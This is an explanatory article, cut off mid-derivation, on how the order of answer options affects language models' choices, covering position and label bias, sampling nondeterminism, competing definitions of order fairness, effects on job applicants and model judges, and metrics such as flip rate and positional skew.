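# Order fairness in multiple-choice and ranking prompts for language models

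## What happens when a language model is given a list of options?

Order fairness means that the arbitrary order of a list should not help or hurt any option, user or model being tested. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that predict what text is likely to follow a given text. People often test what these models know with multiple-choice exams. Companies and researchers also use them to compare essays, rank products and job applicants, or fill in questionnaires in place of people. Whoever writes the list of options usually doesn't think about its order, but the same model may answer differently if the order changes, which researchers call an order effect.

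### Option, label and position

Take the question "Which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature?", with lead, tin, zinc and aluminium to choose from. The right answer is tin. The four metals form a set, and a set has no order. A prompt, the text that a user sends to the model, is a single run of characters, so one metal has to come first. Four options allow 24 orders and five allow 120. Here are two of the 24:

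| Position | Label | One order | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | lead | zinc |
| second | B | tin | aluminium |
| third | C | zinc | lead |
| last | D | aluminium | tin |

An option is one of the items in the list. Its content identifies it, so tin is the same option wherever it appears. An option's label is the letter or number beside it, and its position is its place in the list. Tin is second, with the label B, in the left-hand order and last, with the label D, in the right-hand order.

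Suppose a model answers B to the left-hand list and D to the right-hand list. Both answers mean tin, so the model has made the same choice despite the change in order. Another model answers A both times, but its choice has changed from lead to zinc. A tester who compared only the letters would wrongly conclude that the first model changed its choice and the second did not.

Something other than the melting points may be influencing the model that answers A, but we cannot tell what from these two lists because the letter A is at the top of both. The model may prefer the letter A wherever it appears, which is label bias, or the top option whatever its letter, which is position bias, or it may have some of each. Telling them apart requires breaking the usual pairing of letter and position, for example by printing the letter A beside the third metal or by leaving the letters out.

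Primacy is a bias towards options near the start of a list, and recency is a bias towards options near the end. Both are kinds of position bias, as is a bias towards the middle, which has no name of its own. When four options are lettered A to D in order, recency looks the same as a preference for the letter D.

### From the list to an answer

The prompts in this research are mostly plain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used an instruction to choose only from the lettered choices, followed by the question, the choices and the word "Answer:". Software called a tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

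Hydari and Iqbal (2026) go through that computation step by step in *The Token Not Taken*. The scores depend on the whole sequence so far. At each position, the model can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Two orders of the same four metals are therefore different inputs, and the computation does not guarantee that they lead to the same metal.

Testers have several ways to get from the scores to an answer. The one that takes the least computation is to compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the model's reply would begin, and take the most probable. The model does not have to write anything, and the tester can see when two labels are nearly tied. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model's most likely reply may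 be a full sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", in which case the most probable first token is not a label. Or the reply may begin "A possible answer could be C", in which case the tester would mistake the article "A" for a choice of option A.

The alternative is to let the model write its reply and then extract the choice from the text, by a fixed rule or with a second model. The two methods can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that for some models trained to follow instructions, the most probable first label differed from the written answer in more than 60% of cases. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Google's Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored about 53% by either method. These models are small and some years old, and the mismatch may be larger or smaller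 in others. But an order effect measured by one method may not appear under the other, so a study has to report which it used.

A model can also reason before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, and each new token joins the sequence, so the final choice depends on both the list and everything the model has written since. A prompt can ask for this, and many current models do it unprompted. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot switch the model's thinking off, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no setting that turns reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts requests for token probabilities or a particular temperature only when its reasoning is off. A tester who wants GPT-5.4's probability for each label therefore has to turn reasoning off, and the result may be a poor guide to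 how the model behaves with reasoning on.

### Temperature and repeated calls

Temperature is a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each token. The software turns the scores z into probabilities with this formula, in which T is the temperature:

probability of candidate i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidates whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top candidate's probability to 86.9%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 45.3%. The candidates' ranking is the same at all three temperatures.

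If those four candidates were the labels A to D, two calls with the same prompt would give different answers about 53% of the time at temperature 1 and about 24% of the time at temperature 0.5. So if a model answers tin to one list and zinc to the next, sampling alone may explain the difference.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how often this happens with real questions. They gave a model each question of a four-option general-knowledge test ten times, with the options in the same order, and counted the model as consistent on a question if it made the same choice at least nine times. Meta's small Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% and 94%, but at the lower temperature it consistently gave the same wrong answer on 18%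 of the questions.

Repeated calls at temperature 0 often return different text, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token and the results should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

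According to the post, the differences come from how servers handle traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. When the software kept this order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

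Such tiny rounding differences matter only when the decision is close. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can affect a single-letter answer at only one token, but if the model reasons at length first, any of hundreds of tokens may change. In either case, a tester needs to run each order several times before attributing a change to the order.

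### Questions with a right answer, choices without one, and rankings

The metals question has a correct answer, so reordering the options can turn a right answer into a wrong one and change the model's exam score. Many requests, such as "Which of these metals would you use for a garden sculpture?", have no single correct answer, so a tester can only check whether the model's choice stays the same when the order changes.

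Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) give an example of this second sort in *The Order Effect*. They told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that a son can build a Lego castle and a daughter can design a Lego garden to go with it, and asked it to pick the smarter child. It picked the son when he was option a) and the daughter when she was option a). Guan and colleagues point out that such an answer could start a discussion of gender bias when the cause may be the order. That is possible, but they made only one call per order, and a model choosing at random would name a different child the second time half the time. The example also doesn't show whether the letter or the position affected the answer, because option a) always came first.

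In a ranking request, such as "Sort these metals from the lowest melting point to the highest," the model returns the whole list in a new order. The original order may change which metal the model ranks first, or only how it ranks the rest. The same model can also rank one option first but choose another when asked for a single answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-4 sort the options of each question by how likely they were to be right. On questions of professional law, the correct option came first in 51.7% of the sorted lists, but GPT-4 chose it 66.1% of the time when asked for a single answer. On commonsense questions the two figures were much closer, at 81.3% and 84.3%.

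### The 2023 finding

Earlier work had shown that the order of worked examples in a prompt affects models' answers, and that the order of two replies affects how models compare them. In August 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, at the research company Megagon Labs, studied the effect of reordering answer options. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five sets of questions covering common sense, logical deduction, algebra, chemistry and law, with three to five options per question.

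For each question, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the correct answer to search for option orders that helped the model and orders that hurt it. The gap between the best and worst accuracy they found ranged from roughly 13 to 75 percentage points, with both extremes on the same logic puzzles. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on these puzzles in the original order and between 84.2% and 97.3% when the options were reordered. InstructGPT scored 64.0% in the original order, but reordering could move its score anywhere from 24.6% to 98.7%. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not eliminate the gap. The published version (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024) added Meta's Llama-2-13b, which raised the largest gap to 85 points because its accuracy on algebra could range from 0 to 85%.

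One of their examples is the question "Where would I not want a fox?" GPT-4 correctly answered "hen house" when that option came first, with the letter A. When the hen house was moved to last place, with the letter E, GPT-4 answered "outside bedroom window". That option was fourth, with the letter D, in both lists, so a fixed preference for one letter or position cannot by itself explain the change.

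These gaps are extremes that the tester finds by using the answer key to pick the best and worst order for each question, and no single reshuffling of an exam would produce them. A model that always answered A would show a gap of 100 points, because the tester could put the right answer at A or keep it away. A model that guessed at random would show nearly the same gap if the tester tried all 24 orders of every four-option question. The gaps therefore mix bias with uncertainty, and they do not measure how likely one ordinary change of order is to alter an answer. They also come from 2023 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

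## What would it mean for a model to treat every order fairly?

Most researchers agree that an arbitrary order should make no difference, but they disagree about what should stay the same when the order changes. Some compare the probability of each option across orders, some compare the option the model chooses, and others look only at the model's exam score. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "order-invariant" tells us little unless we know which test the researcher ran.

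Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, use the name "order fairness" for a condition on probabilities:

P(y ∣ q_π) = P(y ∣ q_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two orders of the same items, q_π is the prompt that lists the items in order π, and y is any answer the model might give. Chu and colleagues shuffle either five retrieved documents, only one of which helps with the question, or the worked examples that come before a maths problem or a film review. They do not shuffle answer options.

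The formula also works for answer options if y stands for an option's content and not its letter. The measurements are harder to apply to options because moving a document doesn't change the right answer, but moving the correct option changes its letter. A model might handle one change and not the other.

### Five definitions

Take a question with K options, and let c(π) be the option that the model chooses when the list is in order π. Researchers have used at least five conditions:

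| Name | What has to hold | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | Every option has the same probability in every order | P(a ∣ q_π) = P(a ∣ q_π′) for every option a |
| Same choice | The model chooses the same option in every order | c(π) = c(π′) |
| Equal accuracy | The model is right equally often wherever the correct option stands | A₁ = A₂ = … = A_K |
| Even positions | Over balanced orders, the model chooses every position equally often | f₁ = f₂ = … = f_K = 1/K |
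| Right in every order | The model chooses the correct option g in every order | c(π) = g |

A_j is the share of questions that the model gets right when the correct option is at position j, and f_r is the share of all its answers that are at position r. A set of orders is balanced if every option appears at every position equally often. The smallest balanced set consists of the cyclic rotations of one order, so four options need four orders instead of 24. All five conditions assume that the order itself has no meaning.

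Under **equal probability**, a model gives each option the same probability in every order. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, state this condition for decision models, which return a probability for each answer option in one step, without writing out any reasoning. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, also require it of such models and treat it as an axiom of rational choice. The exact probabilities matter when other software acts on them. Suppose a company passes any decision below 80% confidence to a member of staff. If a model gives the same option 95% in one order and 55% in another, its choice has not changed, but only the second case goes to staff. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, makes a similar point about rewording. A model can choose the correct label under two versions of a question and give it very different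 probabilities.

**Same choice.** After defining equal probability, Liu and colleagues focus on whether the model chooses the same option when the order changes, a property they call "weaker but more practical". It is practical partly because a tester can check it from written answers alone. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, apply it to 18 models that read both text and images. They count a question as changed if any of six orders produces a different option. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) sets the same condition for exam questions and for model judges, models that compare or score other texts. For judges comparing two replies, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls it position consistency.

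**Equal accuracy.** Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ask whether a model does equally well on questions whose answer is A, B, C or D. In their clearest demonstration, they moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original exam, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, also compare total scores as the correct option moves. They call the ideal "permutation invariance", but Chu and colleagues use the same term for equal probability.

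**Even positions.** Zheng and colleagues considered counting how often a model chose each letter, but rejected the idea because the counts depend on the answer key. If half of an exam's correct answers are at C, a perfect model will choose C half the time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by asking every question once per rotation, so that the correct answers appear at each letter equally often. The survey of model judges describes a related measure called "preference fairness", the extent to which a judge favours certain positions.

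Some tests give a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly in every order tested. *MMBench* (2023), a set of multiple-choice questions about images, does this with all rotations of the options, and *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does the same for questions in Polish about images. *PEARL* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses four orders, placing the correct answer once at each of four letters. Liu and colleagues call the share of questions a model gets right in every order worst-case accuracy. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), by McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, asks each question only in its original order and in reverse. This test is easier to pass, because a model that is right in both orders may still be wrong in a third.

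Requiring a right answer in every order nearly eliminates lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options is right 25% of the time in a single order, but it is right in all four rotations for only one question in 256 on average. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) treats this as a drawback because, with many options, the chance score falls almost to zero, which makes it hard to judge how far above chance a model is. It averages over the rotations instead. However, averaging doesn't distinguish a model that is right in half the orders of every question from one that is right in every order of half the questions, because both score 50%.

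### What follows from what

Suppose a model meets the equal-probability condition and the software always takes the most probable option. Each option has the same probability in every order, so if tin is the most probable in one order, it is the most probable in all of them, and the software always picks it.

The argument holds only if one option is more probable than all the others. If tin and lead are tied at 40% each, software that breaks the tie by taking whichever is listed first will choose tin in some orders and lead in others, even though neither probability has changed.

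It also fails if the software draws the answer at random. Say that a model gives tin 70% and the other three metals 10% each, whatever the order. The chance that four independent draws, one for each rotation, all name the same metal is

0.7⁴ + 3 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.24

so about 76% of the time the tester will see at least one change of answer, even though the order has no effect on this model at all. Paruchuri and colleagues check for this in some of their tests by sending the same order six times and seeing how often the answer changes anyway.

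If a model gives each option the same probability in every order, it meets the two conditions on whole exams on average, even when its answers are drawn at random. The model in this example has a 70% chance of being right wherever tin is placed, so its expected accuracy is the same for every position. Over the four rotations, each position holds each metal once, so the model is expected to choose each position 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1 time out of four, which is an even share.

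Ok and colleagues give a simpler argument that a model meeting the same-choice condition chooses each position equally often. Suppose a model chooses tin in all four rotations. Tin appears once in each position, so the model chooses each position once. The same is true of any question on which the model chooses the same option every time, right or wrong. If it does so on every question, each position receives exactly a quarter of the answers.

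The model also has equal accuracy. For any position j, each question has exactly one rotation that puts the correct option there, and the model is right in that rotation exactly when its fixed choice is the correct option. So A_j is the share of questions on which the model's fixed choice is correct, which is the same for every j.

Both proofs depend on balanced orders. In an ordinary exam, the questions with the answer at A are different from those with the answer at D, and they may be easier. A model whose choices never change when the options are reordered could then score better at A than at D without favouring A.

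Neither proof works in reverse. Take four questions with four options each. Whatever the order, a model answers A to the geography question, B to the history question, C to the chemistry question and D to the law question. Each answer is right only when the correct option happens to stand at that letter:

| Question | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
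| History | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Chemistry | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Law | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model is equally accurate whichever letter marks the correct answer, and it uses each letter four times in 16 answers, so it fully meets both conditions on whole exams. Yet on each question, it picks a different option in each of the four rotations.

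Zheng and colleagues wrote that evening out a model's accuracy across letters should make it more robust to changes of position. This is true by definition if robustness means that the exam score stays the same when someone moves all the correct answers to one letter. But the table shows that even perfect balance doesn't guarantee that individual answers stay the same. A real model's changes are unlikely to cancel out exactly, but partial cancelling is enough to make the model look more consistent than its individual answers are.

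Equal accuracy and even positions are also separate from each other, except when there are only two options. With two options and balanced orders, the share of answers at the first position is

f₁ = (A₁ + 1 − A₂) / 2

because the model chooses that position either by being right when the correct option is there or by being wrong when it isn't. This share is one half exactly when A₁ = A₂. With four options the link breaks. A model that always picks the first wrong option in the list has equal accuracy, namely zero everywhere, but puts three quarters of its answers on the first position and the rest on the second. A model can equally well use every letter evenly and be right at only one of them. It would do so if it answered A when the correct option was at A, C when it was at B, D when it was at C and B when it was at D.

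A model can make the same choice in every order and still be wrong, as it is when it always answers lead. Ok and colleagues call a question stable-wrong when a model gives it the same wrong answer in every order. A model for which every question was stable-wrong would meet the same-choice, equal-accuracy and even-positions conditions while scoring zero on the exam. It could still break the equal-probability condition, because the probability it gives to the wrong option may vary with the order. Chu and colleagues raise the same worry about training, where a model can become more consistent by settling on wrong answers.

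The requirement to be right in every order therefore measures both knowledge and consistency. If a model passes it on 60% of questions, then on each of the other 40% it may either change its answer with the order or give the same wrong answer in every order. A consistent wrong answer is not in itself a failure of order fairness.

### Fair to whom?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues open their paper, which introduces a way of hiding the order of listed items from a model, with two short cases. In the first, a model summarises medical papers for a doctor, and they ask whether the doctor can trust the summary if shuffling the papers changes it. In the second, a model comparing candidates slightly favours whoever comes first, which they describe as a problem of algorithmic fairness. They don't develop the argument much further, but the person harmed in the first case is the user, who may get a bad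 answer, while in the second it is one of the candidates being compared.

A candidate can reasonably ask that her chance of selection not depend on her place in the list. Of the five conditions, equal probability comes closest to this. The even-positions condition would not help her much, since a model can spread its choices evenly across positions over a thousand lists and still decide her own case by where her name fell. A slight bias may also affect the same people repeatedly. For example, if employers list applicants by surname, a model that favors early positions will always give an advantage to names early in the alphabet.

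Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found that the order of two résumés significantly affected which one the model selected. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank job applicants, loan applicants and urgent-care patients in groups of four. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places on average. This gain was small, but at 0.094 standard deviations it was nearly twice the largest race or gender effect measured on the same rankings (0.049), though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two effects could be equal. An employer who checked only for racial bias would have missed an arbitrary advantage of at least similar size.

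A different kind of fairness matters when developers compare models by their exam scores. A model that leans towards C gains if the answer key happens to contain many Cs. Equal accuracy across letters prevents this, because moving the correct answers between letters then can't raise or lower the score. The comparison stays fair even if the model's individual answers change with the order. Ok and colleagues compared 41 open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on exams with at least three options. For about 15% of pairs, which model scored higher depended on the rotation.

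When a model judge compares replies from two other models, the model whose reply comes first may have an advantage. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first reply on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could be due to chance. Testers often show each pair in both orders, so that both models face the same conditions, and count a win only if the same reply wins twice. But in the tests of *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and discarding the verdicts on those pairs also discards any real preference the judge had between the replies.

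Users usually see one answer to one list, so errors that cancel out across an exam don't help them. Paruchuri and colleagues argue that people reasonably expect the same evidence to give the same answer, which is the same-choice condition. Someone who wants to know which metal melts first also needs that answer to be correct. If lead and zinc are both wrong, a model that always answers lead is no better for her than one that wavers between the two. It may be worse, because asking again in another order would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

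### Two candidates and three judges

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for one job, and a model has to choose between them. Here are three imaginary judges:

| Judge | Ana's chance when listed first | Ana's chance when listed second | Ana's chance if the order is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first name | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks Ana | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

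When someone shuffles the list beforehand, the judge that always picks the first name gives Ana and Ben an equal chance, but only because of the shuffle. The judge still breaks all five conditions, because the order decides everything. If the employer starts listing applicants alphabetically, Ana gets the job every time. Real models can come close to always picking the first option. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models made to choose between two résumés overwhelmingly took the first, although seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie when they had that option.

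The judge that always picks Ana is perfectly order-invariant, but Ben has no chance. Whether that is unfair depends on facts that reordering can't reveal. If Ana is the better candidate, the judge is right in every order. If Ben is better, it has a stable-wrong answer. If they are equally good, the judge may be responding to her name, her sex or the typeface of her résumé, and a test that only changes the order would not detect this.

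The judge that picks at random meets the equal-probability condition exactly, but it fails the same-choice condition because two calls will name different people half the time. Many people would consider it the fairest of the three judges when the candidates are equally good, but it would be a poor way to hire when one is better. The equal-probability condition requires only that the order not change the odds, and doesn't specify what the odds should be.

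A model can meet the formal conditions while position still decides who wins. Suppose the software sorts every list alphabetically before the model reads it. The model then always sees Ana before Ben, whatever order the employer typed, so neither the probabilities nor the most probable choice can change. Teng and colleagues tried this with two models trained to choose among options. When they sorted the options from Z to A instead of from A to Z, between 7% and 9% of the answers changed. They conclude that sorting only locks in an arbitrary convention. If the model always chose the first name it read, Ana would win every time because her name comes first alphabetically, and shuffling the employer's list would not reveal the reason.

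## How does reordering the options reveal a bias?

To find a bias towards a position or letter, a tester reorders the options and checks which positions and letters the model picks over many questions. A single changed answer isn't enough to show such a bias. The biases the tester can detect depend on which orders they used.

### Counting by option

Ok and colleagues report an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked it which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options, and it answered A in all four rotations of the list. Option A was heat, the correct answer, in the original list and then electrical, solar and light in the other three, so the model gave four different answers to the same question.

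As with the metals, comparing letters would have shown no change here. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore record each order and, before comparing answers, convert every letter back into the option it marked.

The content of the options still affected Phi-3-mini's answers. In the three orders it got wrong, it gave heat 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, against 56%, 56% and 68% for the option at A.

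### Which orders to test

Two options have only two orders, so swapping them covers every case. With longer lists testers have to choose, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly:

| Orders needed per question | 2 options | 4 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Correct answer at each letter in turn | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
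| All K! orders | 2 | 24 | 120 | 3,628,800 |

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented the options in their original order and in reverse, and defined the fluctuation rate as the share of questions on which the two answers differ. This method needs only two orderings, and it exposes a model that always picks the first option. But each option appears in at most two positions. Suppose a model recognises tin as the right answer only when tin is in one of the two middle positions. In the list "lead, tin, zinc, aluminium", tin is second, and in the reversed list it is third. The model answers correctly both times, so the test doesn't reveal that it would fail with tin at either end.

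Rotation would reveal this model's bias, because it puts every option in every position. Zheng and colleagues adopted it as a substitute for running all K! orders, which would take much more compute. However, rotation mostly keeps the same neighbours together. Lead comes immediately before tin in three of the four rotations of the metals list, and never immediately after it. If a model's answer depends on which of two similar options it reads first, rotation varies that order less thoroughly than running all K! orders would.

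Ok and colleagues measured how much rotation misses by running eight open models through all 24 orders of four-option questions. On average, the chosen option changed on 37.7% of questions over the four rotations and on 47.2% over all 24 orders. Of the questions that were stable under rotation, about one in ten changed under another balanced set of four orders. Using only rotations did little harm to comparisons between models, since both rates ranked the combinations of model and exam almost identically.

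A random sample of orders avoids rotation's fixed neighbours and works for lists of any length. Paruchuri and colleagues draw six orders per question. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that returns a decision without writing any text, rotates lists of up to five options and uses six random orders for lists of 12. It uses the same six for every question and every model, so all the models get identical lists. The drawback of random orders is that an option may not appear equally often in each position. Tin might be first in three orders and last in none. With four options, six orders can't be balanced, because six isn't a multiple of four.

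The remaining test in the table moves every correct answer to the same letter, as Zheng and colleagues did with LLaMA-30B. It needs an answer key, and it can't detect when a model switches from one wrong option to another. Opposite changes on different questions also cancel out in the total score.

A tester who has already run every rotation of the options can find the score with every correct answer at C without running the model again. Exactly one rotation of each question puts the correct option at C, so the tester can calculate the score from the model's answers to those rotations.

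### Why more orders find more changes

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the orders tested. A question counts if any two orders produce different options, so testing more orders can raise the flip rate but cannot lower it.

The rise can be large. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, gave three small open models questions about videos, with the options in ten orders, and then recalculated the flip rate from smaller samples of the same answers:

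| Orders used | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 25.3% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |

The models and questions are the same in every column. A reader who saw 25% in one paper and 54% in another might conclude that the second model was twice as sensitive to order, when the second tester had only tried more orders. Paruchuri and colleagues warn that flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same number of orders.

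Testing more orders is guaranteed to find at least as many answer changes only when the new orders are added to the old ones. Four well-chosen orders may find more changes than six different ones. In tests by Ok and colleagues, the four rotations gave a slightly higher flip rate (37.7%) than four orders picked at random (35.7%).

The flip rate also counts a question the same whether one in ten of the model's answers differs from the rest or the answers are evenly split.

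### One bias score, two causes

The flip rate measures how often the answer changes, but not whether the changing answers favour the top of the list. To measure that, a tester can count how many answers fall on each position. Let fᵣ be the share of all answers at position r, over a balanced set of orders. A model with no overall lean has fᵣ = 1/K everywhere, and the usual summary of its departure from this is the standard deviation:

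std(f) = √[ (1/K) Σᵣ (fᵣ − 1/K)² ]

Ok and colleagues prove that this score is always the product of two simpler quantities. The proof takes only a few lines.

As the last section showed, over a balanced set of orders the questions on which the model never changes its choice add the same number of answers to every position. Any unevenness must come from the questions that flip. Let F be the flip rate and gᵣ the share of the flipping questions' answers at position r. Then

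fᵣ = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × gᵣ

and subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

fᵣ − 1/K = F × (gᵣ − 1/K)

The deviation at every position is F times the deviation among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation scales by the same factor:

std(f) = F × std(g)

Ok and colleagues call std(g) the positional skew. It is zero when the flipping questions' answers are spread evenly across positions. With four options, its maximum is 0.433, which occurs when all of those answers fall on one position.

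Two imaginary models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four rotations, giving 400 answers per model. The letters A to D stay in order, so each letter always marks the same position. Model X flips on 20 questions, and 55% of its answers to those questions are A, with 15% for each of the other letters. Model Y flips on 60 questions but favors A much less, with 35% of its answers to those questions at A and 21.67% at each of the other letters.

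| | Answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, 80 stable questions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model X, 20 flipping questions | 44 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Model X, total** | **124** | **92** | **92** | **92** |
| Model Y, 40 stable questions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model Y, 60 flipping questions | 84 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| **Model Y, total** | **124** | **92** | **92** | **92** |

The totals are identical, so any score calculated from them would be the same for both models. Model X has a skew of √[(0.30² + 3 × 0.10²) / 4] = 0.1732, and 0.20 × 0.1732 = 0.0346. Model Y has a skew of √[(0.10² + 3 × 0.0333²) / 4] = 0.0577, and 0.60 × 0.0577 = 0.0346.

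Reordering the options can change Model Y's answer to three questions in five. It can change Model X's answer to only one in five, but on those questions the first option has a large advantage.

A skew of zero is just as ambiguous. It can come from a model that never changes its choice, or from one that flips on every question, like the model in the last section that used a different letter for each of four subjects.

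Neither factor requires an answer key, so a tester can calculate both for questions that have no correct answer. The orders have to be balanced, however. If tin is first in three of a tester's four orders, a model that always chooses tin will seem to favour the first position. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead of a balanced set, std(f) typically differed from the product by about a sixth, and in the worst case by more than two thirds. Their correction uses the known position of each option to calculate how much unevenness the stable questions contributed, then subtracts it.

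The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any model, whatever causes its answers to change. It therefore can't explain why a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, or why it favors certain positions.

### Accuracy by position

When there is an answer key, a tester can instead measure how the model's accuracy depends on the position of the correct option. Zheng and colleagues do this with RStd, the standard deviation of recalls. The recall for a letter is the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer has that letter. A simpler summary is the accuracy gap by position, which is the highest recall minus the lowest.

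Zheng and colleagues calculated RStd from a single order of each exam, which works only if the questions with the answer at A are about as hard as those with the answer at D. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, show that this assumption can fail. In one of their tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the option with the highest score became its answer. Position could not bias these answers, yet the model was right on 83.5% to 86.6% of the MMLU questions with the answer at A, B or C, and on only 77.4% of those with the answer at D.

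The reason was in the exam itself, where the correct answer to 41 of the questions was an option such as "all of the above", and 37 of those answers were at D. A model that can't see the other options is unlikely to judge such an answer correctly. Without these questions, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%.

Hanna and Feng avoid the problem in their other tests by calculating RStd over all the rotations, so that the same questions count towards every letter. Calculated this way, RStd splits much as std(f) does. Let S be the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and let hⱼ be its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at position j. Questions with a stable wrong answer contribute nothing, so the accuracy at position j is

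Aⱼ = S + F × hⱼ

S is the same for every position and drops out of any comparison between them. This leaves

RStd = F × std(h)

accuracy gap = F × (highest hⱼ − lowest hⱼ)

Suppose Model X gets 70 of its 80 stable questions right. On the 20 that flip, it is right 18 times when the correct option is at A and 8 times when it is at each other letter. Its overall accuracy is then 88% with the correct option at A and 78% with it elsewhere, a gap of 10 points. The formula gives the same result, 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.10. RStd is 4.3 points.

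The flip rate is a factor in both scores, but std(h) differs from the positional skew. Ok and colleagues show this with a model that alternates between two options. For example, it might answer lead, tin, lead, tin over the four rotations of lead, tin, zinc, aluminium, which means picking the first, third, third and first positions. If tin is the correct answer, the model is right when tin is first or third and wrong when it is second or last, so the gap on this question is 100 points. If zinc were correct, the same choices would be wrong every time and the gap would be zero.

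In practice, std(h) and the skew usually rise and fall together. Their rank correlation was 0.92 across the 41 open models and 12 exams in Ok and colleagues' study.

RStd can fall sharply while the flip rate barely changes, so someone who looks only at RStd might think a model's order effects have nearly disappeared. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice on 54.7% of questions when it answered directly and on 53.3% when the prompt told it to reason first, a difference small enough to be chance. RStd, however, fell from 5.56 points to 0.81. Dividing each RStd by its flip rate shows that std(h) fell from roughly 10 points to 1.5. With reasoning, the model's accuracy on the questions where it changed its answer hardly depended on the position of the correct option.

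### How accuracy limits the flip rate

An accurate model has little room to change its mind. If only one option is correct, a model that chooses two different options must be wrong at least once. Suppose it answers N questions in K rotations, with average accuracy A. It gives NK(1 − A) wrong answers in total, and every flipping question uses up at least one of them. Therefore

F ≤ K × (1 − A)

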